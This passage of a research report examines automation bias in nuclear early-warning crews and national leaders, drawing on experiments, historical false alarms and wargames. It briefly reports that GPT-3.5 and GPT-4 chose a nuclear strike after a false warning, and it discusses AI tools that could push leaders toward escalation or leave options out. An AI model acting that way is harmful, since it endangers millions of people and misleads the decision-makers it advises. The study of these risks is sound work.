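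The experiment with 88 students tested how such experience develops. Every student's session ended with a wrong diagnosis after either five or 20 correct ones. For half of the students, the session also began with a wrong diagnosis. Students could tell when they had ordered the wrong repair because the warning light stayed red.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
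|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, one earlier failure cut commission errors by about three quarters. With so few errors, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Almost all of the difference comes from the students who saw only five correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups made nearly the same number of errors, so the table gives little support for a lasting effect.

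The effect on checking seems to have lasted at least two hours. Over four half-hour blocks, students who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap did not shrink. The students who saw the failure trusted the aid much less afterward, and their trust recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, yet they went on checking. An instructor who relied on a trust questionnaire might wrongly conclude that the lesson had worn off.

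Students made no more commission errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, although Manzey and colleagues had expected them to. But 20 correct diagnoses over two hours do not reproduce months on duty, and the researchers acknowledge that such effects normally develop over months and years.

These results seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The two are compatible if "prevent" means eliminate, since warnings and practice with failures reduced commission errors without eliminating them. In a simulated nuclear crisis, however, an earlier failure by the AI did eliminate the effect of its advice.

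### A failure of a different kind

Real aids rarely fail in the way trainees have practised. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether practice with one kind of failure protects people against another. The researchers analysed data from 23 engineering students, who used an aid that reported and diagnosed faults in the life-support system. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for some students and detected all ten for the others. The researchers told both groups that the aid could fail, and gave feedback after each training unit so that nobody overlooked the missed faults.

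The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Told that the aid could fail | Told, and practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14 | 19 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second time, the students who hadn't practiced had caught up, so one failure of the aid seems to have taught them about as much as the training would have. However, most of them had overlooked a fault by then.

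The practice did not reduce commission errors. About three quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, split almost equally between the two groups. When checking earlier diagnoses, both groups had opened only about 60% of the relevant readings. The numbers are small, but earlier work by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that the aid performs.

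This specificity seems to conflict with the finding by Foroughi and colleagues that people who monitor several aids tend to trust them as one system. The tasks may explain the difference, because Foroughi's participants divided their gaze among three similar displays, whereas watching a quiet system and checking a diagnosis are different activities that a student can learn separately. If the same is true of threat warning, exercises with false alarms would make a crew more careful about alarms but no quicker to notice an attack that the system had missed.

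### Rejecting correct advice

Training that makes people more sceptical could also make them reject correct advice. The results of the failure-exposure experiments cover checking and the acceptance of errors, but not how often students rejected correct diagnoses. In Manzey's first experiment, the researchers told students to check everything, and those with an aid still correctly diagnosed nearly 100% of the faults for which its advice was right, so the warning did not make them reject much correct advice. But the readings in that task showed whether a diagnosis was right, so careful checking normally confirmed a correct one. A radar picture can be ambiguous, and a sceptical operator might then override a correct label.

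Even a small increase in the rejection of correct advice could cancel the benefit. One earlier failure lowered the share of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis by 16 percentage points. If an aid is right 20 times for each time it is wrong, rejecting an extra 0.8% of its correct advice would cause as many errors as that improvement prevents. If it is right 200 times for each error, rejecting an extra 0.08% would have the same effect. An experiment would need thousands of decisions with correct advice to detect a change that small.

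Counting errors this way treats them as equally harmful. Most missile alarms may be false, so extra scepticism would usually be right, but rejecting a real alarm could be far worse than accepting a false one.

Training may also exaggerate how often the aid fails. Bahner's training included two missed faults in ten, and a crew that learned from such exercises might expect an aid that errs once in a thousand cases to fail about as often. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees the aid's real error rate. They could also add correct but doubtful-looking alarms to the exercises and record how many the crew rejects.

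## How far the findings apply to early-warning crews

In most of the experiments, one person sat at a screen, faced frequent threats and had to answer within seconds. An early-warning crew belongs to a larger organisation and follows written procedures for comparing sources and reporting upward. Those procedures might protect it from automation bias, depending on what its members actually do in the first minutes after an alert.

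### What a crew does after an alert

US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated a series of false alarms in 1980 and described the American warning procedure in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites look for the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then look for the missile itself. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so a reflection that fools a satellite should not fool a radar. The armed forces call this dual phenomenology and still depend on it. Satellite data alone cannot give unambiguous warning of a strategic attack, according to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a US Space Force directive.

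*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command that divides early warning into three steps. In detection, operators and their software separate a missile launch or nuclear explosion from background such as solar glare. In discrimination, they work out whether the missile's path threatens the United States or its interests. In notification, they send the result to the command centres. If the warning is of an attack on North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, then judges whether the attack is real. In the 1980s the commander also stated high or low confidence, and high confidence required confirmation from more than one kind of sensor.

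A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites report the launch within about two minutes, and radar can confirm it roughly three to seven minutes later. A missile from a nearby submarine arrives much sooner and could destroy radars and command posts, so a crew may have only a few minutes to reach a judgement.

In 1980 four command posts shared the task: NORAD in Colorado, the bomber and missile headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, a centre in the Pentagon and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and the radars facing the coasts sent their data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four. NORAD also sent the other three its analysis, so duty officers could compare two versions of the same attack. Data from the remaining sensors went only to NORAD, so the other posts had no separate radar picture of an attack by land-based missiles.

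When the data were ambiguous, the posts held a telephone conference, and more senior people joined if the threat seemed possible. Hart and Goldwater give the number of conferences at each level.

| Conference | Who joined | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
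| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior personnel, including the President | 0 |

Crews evaluated possible threats about twice a week, and none was an attack. Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects: a spent rocket falling out of orbit, and four missiles that Soviet submarines fired in training. The other two came from false data inside NORAD's equipment.

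Hayes explains that commanders of regional crews, who warn troops about shorter-range missiles, accept more false reports in exchange for speed. In peacetime an operator must take two actions to release a warning, such as pressing the release button twice, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. Because the same person takes both actions, the second guards against a slip of the hand but not against a wrong judgement. A rate of commission errors measured in a regional crew would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a crew that warns of nuclear attack.

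### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario of a mass missile attack accidentally entered NORAD's live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memorandum, relays the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, but within 60 seconds officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that it did not fit their other data. The satellites and radars were working normally, yet the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed nothing, although NORAD's display had more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

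Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. By then, air-defence fighters had taken off, along with the airborne command post meant to carry national leaders in a nuclear war.

The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives a less reassuring account. It reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the warning, that an attack was under way. This conclusion conflicts with Brown's account, though the missile counts may be compatible because his figure covers only submarine-launched missiles. Brown was writing to a president who wanted to know whether the system was safe, so he had a reason to stress how well it had worked. If the Archive's version is right, the NORAD crew made a commission error and people elsewhere contained it. The 1979 incident is therefore a doubtful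 example of a crew correctly overriding its aid.

The record for 1980 is clearer. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

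Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the reported launches did not follow any sequence expected in an attack, and the displays at different posts disagreed. The false data came from a faulty chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages with zeros in the space for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its crew could not see the false attack that the other posts were seeing.

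Three days later, engineers trying to find the fault reproduced it, and SAC again sent its bomber crews to start their engines. The duty officer was following an instruction to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. SAC afterwards told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data.

An experiment that scored every response to a false alarm as an error would count two commission errors here. But even a small probability of attack can justify starting bombers' engines, because doing so does little harm and is easily reversed, and bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater reasonably called it prudent. The take-off of the Pacific Command's airborne command post on 3 June is harder to defend, because NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. The crew was carrying out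 a step in the conference procedure that nobody had stopped.

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false reports.

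Petrov had less evidence than the American crews. Missiles take several minutes to come within a radar's view, so the lack of radar detections was of little use to him at first, and he relied mainly on his idea of what an attack would look like. That idea would have misled him if an attack had begun with a few missiles. Most of what we know about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, which are weaker evidence than an investigation carried out within months.

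The American crew that had the most trouble was the one in 1979, which saw coherent data. The scenario was designed to look like an attack, and officers could reject it only by checking the sensors. In 1980 the numbers made no sense, and almost any attentive officer would have doubted them.

### Why these cases give no rate of error

Estimating an error rate requires a count of all the false warnings that crews might have believed, as well as the ones they did believe. These cases are too few for such an estimate. Even if crews rejected all four false warnings (one in 1979, two in 1980 and one in 1983), they would do so one time in 16 if their true chance of accepting each warning were one in two.

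The 147 possible threats are a larger sample, and none led to a missile attack conference. At 95% confidence, zero errors in 147 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. With two possible threats a week, a 2% rate would mean about two errors a year. Most of the 147 were probably easy to dismiss, so even this limit is a poor guide to how often crews would err on a convincing false warning.

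The known cases are also a selected group, made public because investigators reported them, governments declassified papers or participants talked. If one crew believed a false warning and another post corrected it, the mistake may never have been recorded. The record is unlikely to include an error that led to nuclear war, because few people would have survived to document it. Each outcome depended on the whole chain of command posts, so it cannot show how often any single crew was wrong.

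The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and friendly-fire incidents made up 18% of Patriot engagements in the 2003 Iraq War, according to the Army Research Laboratory. But these cases were selected for their outcomes, as were the cases of correct overrides.

False warnings also cannot show how often a crew would reject a real one, because no real attack has tested the crews. Hart and Goldwater noted an air of confusion on 3 June after everyone had agreed that the data were false. They asked whether controllers who were good at recognising bad data could have coped with a real attack that began with bad data.

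### Experiments with naval and air-defence officers

The US Navy's research programme on tactical decisions under stress tested experienced officers in a simulation of a ship's combat centre. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes tests that used the Navy's existing equipment in scenarios with many ambiguous aircraft over crowded coastal waters. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some formed a view of a track early and kept it whatever they learned later.

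The researchers then built a prototype aid that left most of the judgement to the officers. It drew each aircraft's past course and height, and showed which responses were due and when. It also listed the evidence for and against the system's assessment of a track, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. Eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four scenarios, two of them with the prototype beside their usual equipment.

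Teams using the prototype identified more of the important aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it. They were more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or point their targeting radars at more tracks, so they were no more provocative. They also talked less, mainly because they no longer had to ask each other for basic data.

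These results favour aids that organise the evidence, but the experiment measured performance, not automation bias, and did not test what the teams did when the system's threat assessment was wrong. The officers looked most often at the displays that summarised a track at a glance. They valued the list of evidence for and against when data conflicted and they had time to read it. A warning crew with only a few minutes might not read that list, the one display that gave reasons to doubt an alarm.

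In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Leonard Adelman of George Mason University used the Patriot simulator at Fort Bliss, Texas, to study how the order of information affects air-defence officers. Experienced personnel could reach different conclusions about a track when they received the same information in a different order. They kept their first impression if they could explain away the latest item, and otherwise they went with the latest item. The effect appeared both in individuals and in two-person teams.

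Satellites can detect a launch before radars can, so a missile-warning crew would nearly always receive the satellite alarm before any radar evidence. If the radar then showed nothing, officers who could explain why, perhaps because the missiles were still below the horizon or an enemy was jamming the radar, would probably go on believing the alarm. The horizon explanation would be sound only for the first few minutes. A display showing when each radar should first be able to detect the missiles would let the crew know when that explanation no longer held.

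### Two people at one console

Members of warning crews rarely work alone, and a second person might catch what the first overlooks. Skitka's experiment on warnings and prompts also tested this idea by comparing crews with individuals. The comparison appears in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), and her NASA report gives the details.

Earlier research found that the presence of other people can make someone try harder, but also that people tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. In one study that Skitka cites, people who watched for brief flashes on a screen in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who did so alone.

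In each of the 48 pairs, a "pilot" steered with the joystick and pressed all the buttons. A "co-pilot" helped watch the gauges and map while doing two-digit multiplications, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The researchers told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

Crew size made no detectable difference to either kind of error. On average, crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. If two people had checked independently and either could have prevented an error, these averages imply that a pair would have followed about 1.8 wrong instructions and missed about 0.6 events. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large, but it could have missed a small one.

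The design leaves open several possible reasons for the failure. Both students read the same instruction on the same screen at the same moment, so it may have influenced them in the same way. Each may have assumed that the other was checking. The co-pilot also had sums to do and could stop a mistake only by speaking up. A parallel NASA simulator study of professional pilots in two-person crews also found errors, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

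The students' result is a good reason not to count a second person at the same display as a second check. It applies less to separate command posts. In June 1980 the posts had different displays and some direct sensor data, and the disagreement between their displays was one of the clues that the attack warning was false.

### From the laboratory to the warning centre

Six differences between the experiments and a warning crew's work could change how often the crew defers to its system.

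| Difference | Typical experiment | Warning crew | Likely effect on automation bias | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Threats are frequent | No attack has ever occurred | Fewer false alarms accepted, but more faith in silence | Moderate |
| Feedback | Often after every trial, sometimes none | Every attack warning so far has proved false | Lower while false alarms are fresh in memory | Weak |
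| Stakes | Course credit or small payments | Possibly nuclear war | Unclear | Weak |
| Training | A few minutes or hours | Long professional training | Lower | Moderate |
| Independent data | Present in some tasks, absent in others | Satellites and radars | Lower, if the crew compares them | Strongest of the six |
| Authority to override | Anyone can reject the advice | Depends on rank and standing instructions | Higher if objecting is difficult | Weak |

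The evidence on base rates comes mostly from searches without an aid, in which people demanded more evidence before reporting a rare target. A warning crew has good reason to do the same, but this would also delay its acceptance of a real alarm. Nobody has measured this delay in warning crews.

Crews receive two kinds of feedback that might affect their trust in the system in opposite ways. Hayes reports that operators at the Colorado base that runs the warning satellites see between six and 20 missile launches on a quiet shift, so they constantly see the system recognise real missiles. But warnings of an attack on their own country have always been wrong. In 1980 NORAD's spokesmen estimated that faults in computers and communications produced false information two or three times a year. In a 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, Congress's auditors at GAO blamed poor management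 and inadequate computers. Those faults gave crews unplanned practice with a failing aid, which they would get less of with more reliable equipment. In experiments, such practice reduced commission errors.

High stakes might make a crew check more carefully, but accuracy did not clearly improve when Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable or when participants in the spam-review experiment risked losing money. No laboratory can reproduce the fear of starting a nuclear war, which would discourage a crew from reporting an attack, or the fear of failing to report a real one, which would encourage it.

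Professional training probably helps, as the West Point cadets' results suggest, but trained sonar operators still accepted some wrong cues. Warning crews also know large attacks only from exercises, so a false warning made from exercise data will look exactly as they have learned to expect. This may be why NORAD's staff did not recognise the 1979 scenario at once.

Independent data settled the American cases of 1979 and 1980, when officers cited working sensors that showed no missiles. But people can have such data and not use it, as when Skitka's students ignored accurate gauges. Warning crews have an advantage over those students because they are required to compare the sensors, and people at other command posts compare them too.

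The advantage disappears if the crew sees only a combined verdict. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* says China's early-warning system probably lacks the safeguard of two separate kinds of sensor data. It also describes Chinese interest in merging data from different sensors and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. Merging may well improve accuracy. But if software combines satellite and radar data before anyone looks at them, a crew that doubts the result, like the students who had to decide on a drone strike from memory, has no separate readings to check it against.

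A duty officer who dismisses a warning may have to justify the decision to a superior and will bear the blame if the attack is real, whereas a participant in an experiment can reject the aid's advice without explaining why. Standing instructions can remove the choice, as SAC's did for alerting bombers before June 1980. Other arrangements make it easier to express doubt. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it, which lets a NORAD officer report low confidence without also deciding what happens to the bombers. The evidence on authority consists of written rules and a few incidents, so it cannot show how much more often crews would object if objecting were easier.

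## How far the findings apply to national leaders

National leaders are further from the sensors than warning crews are. In a nuclear crisis, a US president would probably meet the defence secretary, military commanders and other aides, who would review the intelligence and present options, according to Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world*. The president alone would then decide, and could ignore all the advice. Software could influence that decision by producing the warning, summarising the intelligence, forecasting casualties or drafting the options, even if the president never used it directly. Researchers cannot experiment on presidents in a crisis, so the evidence comes from members of the public, students, officials and legislators, many of them playing a role.

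### A simulated crisis with North Korea

Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration* (2024), describes the most direct test, an undergraduate thesis experiment in which 113 people decided whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Each person worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators ranging from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in communications that might precede an attack. Participants had 105 seconds per crisis to read the indicators (about four seconds each), estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

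One group worked without help. Two others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had set its contents. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned whether North Korea had launched. The assessments shown to one aided group roughly matched the outcome all four times, while the other group was shown an absurdly high risk for one crisis that looked harmless.

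In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the probability of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | People | Launched in the fifth crisis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| AI right in all four earlier crises | 35 | 11 | 31.4% |
| AI wrong in one earlier crisis | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |

Tao's summary gives only percentages, but these counts are the only whole numbers that fit them and add up to 113 people. The difference between 11 launches and 3 is unlikely to be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred. But the AI's advice could have raised the launch rate by anywhere from 4 to 41 percentage points. If two more people in the unaided group had launched, chance could plausibly have explained the whole gap.

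The sample was also so small that the near-identical rates of 8.8% and 9.1% are compatible with the AI still raising launches by up to about 13 percentage points after participants had seen it fail. The result agrees with the life-support experiments, in which one earlier failure made people check more, but it doesn't establish that a failure in training removes the effect.

The AI's advice may have worked partly by raising participants' own estimates of the risk of a North Korean attack. Participants became more likely than not to launch once their estimate exceeded roughly 61%, and these estimates correctly predicted 89% of their decisions. Those whose AI had always been right also gave higher estimates in the fifth crisis. An AI figure of 67% is just above the 61% threshold, so a participant who believed it had a reason to launch even without the AI's recommendation. Participants saw the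 figure and the recommendation together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The study's design limits how far the 31.4% rate applies to leaders. The rate comes from one test crisis, and different indicators or a figure of 55% might have produced a very different result. No group received the same assessment from a human analyst, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to advice. In the aircraft survey, people deferred to a well-tested human analyst slightly more often than to a well-tested algorithm. Some of the 11 may have reasoned soundly, because the AI had been right four times out of four.

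Participants could only launch or not launch, whereas a real president could also put forces on alert, ask for another sensor reading or telephone the other side. Participants who wanted to do something short of war had no way to say so. About 68% of all participants reported no relevant expertise, and only 7%, or about eight people, knew about nuclear security.

Tao argues that the effect in a real crisis could be smaller or larger. Leaders might think harder when the stakes are real, and research suggests they are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under more stress, might have seen the system work for years, and might rely on software that analyses thousands of indicators. The number of indicators may matter most, because a president could not read them all, as Tao's participants could when there were only 25.

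Tao also gave the survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models that are now long out of date. After the AI's false warning, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Neither launched without the warning.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute (IFSH) tested a different part of the problem, the few minutes a president would have to respond to a missile warning. In their virtual-reality simulation, the participant plays a president who learns that missiles are heading for the United States and has 15 minutes to respond before they destroy the country's land-based missiles. The retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

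Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to *The Nuclear Biscuit*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. A later seminar announcement from the program describes one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner and Kütt concluded that a president facing an incoming strike may not weigh costs and consequences as nuclear policy assumes.

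Public accounts differ on how many people launched. In a newspaper report reproduced in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that most people had so far "picked an escalatory option and only very few decided not to respond". Introducing a later interview with Weiner in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles reports that two-thirds launched, even when they had heard that the warning might be false. Both statements could be true if early players launched more often than later ones, or if some players failed to decide in time. Neither account gives separate figures for students and professionals.

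For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, with release set for December 2025.

The simulation has no automated adviser, so it cannot measure automation bias. But many participants ordered retaliation on a warning they could not confirm. Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. Much of that pressure came from the prospect of losing the land-based missiles. A president who was willing to lose them, or who relied on submarines to retaliate later, would have far longer to find out whether the warning was real.

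In January 2022, members of Congress from both parties and more than 30 senior congressional staff tried the simulation, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. Those sessions were demonstrations, so they provide no data on how real decision-makers choose.

### How the list of options changes the choice

Players of the Nuclear Biscuit chose from three strike options, and anyone who wanted to hold back had to think of that themselves. Weiner therefore ran a survey experiment in which some people could explicitly choose not to launch and others saw only strikes with different death tolls. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) reports that more people declined to launch when the list included the option not to. Some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths chose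 not to launch. Weiner thinks these people wanted to refuse but lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option nobody had offered.

Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente describe the same pattern in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, writing that most people choose some form of retaliation when the list has no such option. They cite the full study, by Weiner and four colleagues, as a manuscript. Neither account gives percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

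Psychologist Paul Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) provide firmer numbers on a related question in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. In autumn 2024, they asked 2,957 American adults about an invented war with Iran that the United States was going to win. Participants could continue the ground war, in which more Americans would die, or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Half first considered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and half considered one that would kill 2 million. Later, everyone chose again with both strikes among the options.

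| First choice offered | Preferred a nuclear strike at first | Preferred either strike when both were available |
|---|---|---|
| Ground war or a strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Ground war or a strike killing 2 million | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Adding the smaller strike raised support for using nuclear weapons by 12 points. The increase came mainly from 169 people, about one in five of those who had first preferred the ground war. Many of them explained that 100,000 deaths seemed much better than 2 million, although the ground war was still available and would kill far fewer people. Adding the larger strike made almost no difference to overall support. This goes against the popular account of the research, in which an extreme option makes a smaller one look acceptable.

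Some of the change might have another cause. Everyone saw the single strike first and the pair second, and no group answered twice with the same options. The second question also told participants that the military had revised its plan, which may have seemed like a reason to reconsider. About 70% of all choices were still for the ground war.

Support also depended on the forecast of American losses. The share of people who preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 was 13.8% when the scenario gave no figure for those losses and 50% when it projected 40,000 American deaths. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

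These results matter for automated advice because software can supply both the options and the forecast. Developers are already building language-model tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and draft courses of action, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). A president might choose freely from such a tool's list and never notice that it had left out the best option. Most experiments on automation bias would not detect this influence, because they count how often people accept a recommendation. A human staff officer's list could have the same effect, however, and none of these surveys compared the two.

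### Would a leader defer to a machine?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders would not hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. People who reach high office are very confident in themselves, and the article describes it as hard to imagine them deferring to an AI even on a Supreme Court nomination. Authoritarian leaders guard their authority even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch.

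The article also cites public opinion and law. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time, so a leader who proposed relying on it for nuclear war would lose political support. An American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

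On the opposing view, a leader would reject an order from a machine, but the danger arises in the steps before the final order. Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that nuclear decision-making also includes assessment, review and consultation. A rule that only a human may order a launch leaves those steps open to automation. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, expect AI to change how fast a president's advisers work, how they perceive events and how readily they fall into groupthink. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that such tools could push leaders towards escalation by speeding up decisions to use force and making an uncertain situation look certain. It relies on theory and on reported uses of AI targeting in Gaza and Ukraine, so it proposes a mechanism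 but does not measure it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether leaders would know that a judgement came from a machine. A confident president may well dismiss a strike recommendation that an adviser attributes to a computer. But if the commander of NORAD says that an attack is under way, the president hears a senior officer's judgement and may not learn how much of it came from software.

The AI Frontiers article includes some evidence against its own reassurance. It says that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, who thought the fakes were real and were not knowingly trusting a machine. It also notes that leaders in a crisis tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that new weapons could cut decision time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

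The public's stated distrust of AI is poor evidence of whether people would rely on it, because people do not always act as they say they would, as the airline pilots who received the false fire warning showed. Leaders who say they would never rely on a machine may be right about themselves, but only their behaviour could confirm it.

### Are leaders less easily led than the public?

The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and the Israeli personnel preferred human sources to an automated aid. Both results support the view that trained decision-makers do not automatically obey computers. But participants in both studies knew which advice came from a machine, and the Israeli preference for human sources disappeared when the information was more detailed. The results may therefore not apply to a president, whose briefing would normally be detailed and come from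 people.

Evidence on politicians is scarcer. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the British public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. In the scenario, Russia warned NATO countries not to help Estonia, and the researchers varied whether it threatened nuclear use and whether a computer would carry out the threat. Members of the public, but not members of parliament, thought an automated threat more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use than one that humans would carry out.

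Politicians may worry less about automation going wrong, which would make them more likely to trust an automated warning. A simpler explanation is that a sample drawn from a parliament of 650 members has to be small, and small samples miss modest effects. The question also concerned a Russian launch system. A respondent could be unworried by an enemy's computer, or think the threat a bluff, and still distrust advice from their own side's computer.

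Other research suggests that office and expertise offer limited protection against bias. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott asked people how they would feel after a significant military escalation against their country. In their military sample, 89% expected to feel very angry and only 29% very afraid. Anger tends to make people see risks as lower and accept more of them. The researchers argue that presidents and generals share the public's biases because they have the same human brains. That is plausible, but the survey measured how people expected to feel, not what they would decide, and a president would have advisers whose job is to slow things down.

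Psychologists disagree about how much laboratory experiments can tell us. The neuroscientist Moran Cerf has drawn lessons for nuclear crises from a game in which people pretended to be merchants buying unknown fruit. Baruch Fischhoff, who studies decision-making at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in the Deccan Herald article to using such work as a basis for advice on the fate of the world. The same objection applies less strongly to the North Korea experiment, because its participants faced a warning and a decision about whether to launch.

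### Wargames with officials

Wargames put experienced people in a situation closer to a real crisis. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes a crisis game the institute ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised one invented nuclear power in a confrontation with another. The organisers told some players, chosen at random, how capable the rival's AI was and left the others uncertain.

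This knowledge made no significant difference to the players' choices. In both groups, more than 60% combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and nobody relied on military action alone. With 29 players, the game could have detected only a large difference.

The players had no AI adviser, so the game did not test whether they would defer to one. CSIS writes that no senior leader is likely to cede all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, which is reasonable but untested by the game. The players did worry about automation bias on the other side, fearing that the rival's automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance for preparations to attack.

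In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) compared a human crisis committee with GPT-4 playing the same committee. In a December 2023 game, each separately handled a confrontation between the United States and China near Taiwan. The humans threatened force, launched cyber operations and imposed broad sanctions, while the AI mostly tried to limit the confrontation. China backed down against the humans but attacked two Taiwanese island groups, Kinmen and Matsu, when facing the AI.

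The AI also proposed measures the human players had not thought of, including evacuation plans and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda. The players said afterwards that they would have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. This is the closest the wargames come to showing officials accepting a machine's advice. But the players were describing what they might have done, and the suggestions filled gaps in their plans without contradicting their judgement. Adopting a suggested evacuation plan is also very different from believing a warning of incoming missiles.

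The different endings do not show whether a cautious AI invites attack, because Jaffer and Jones ran a single game, Americans played China, and those players were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions.

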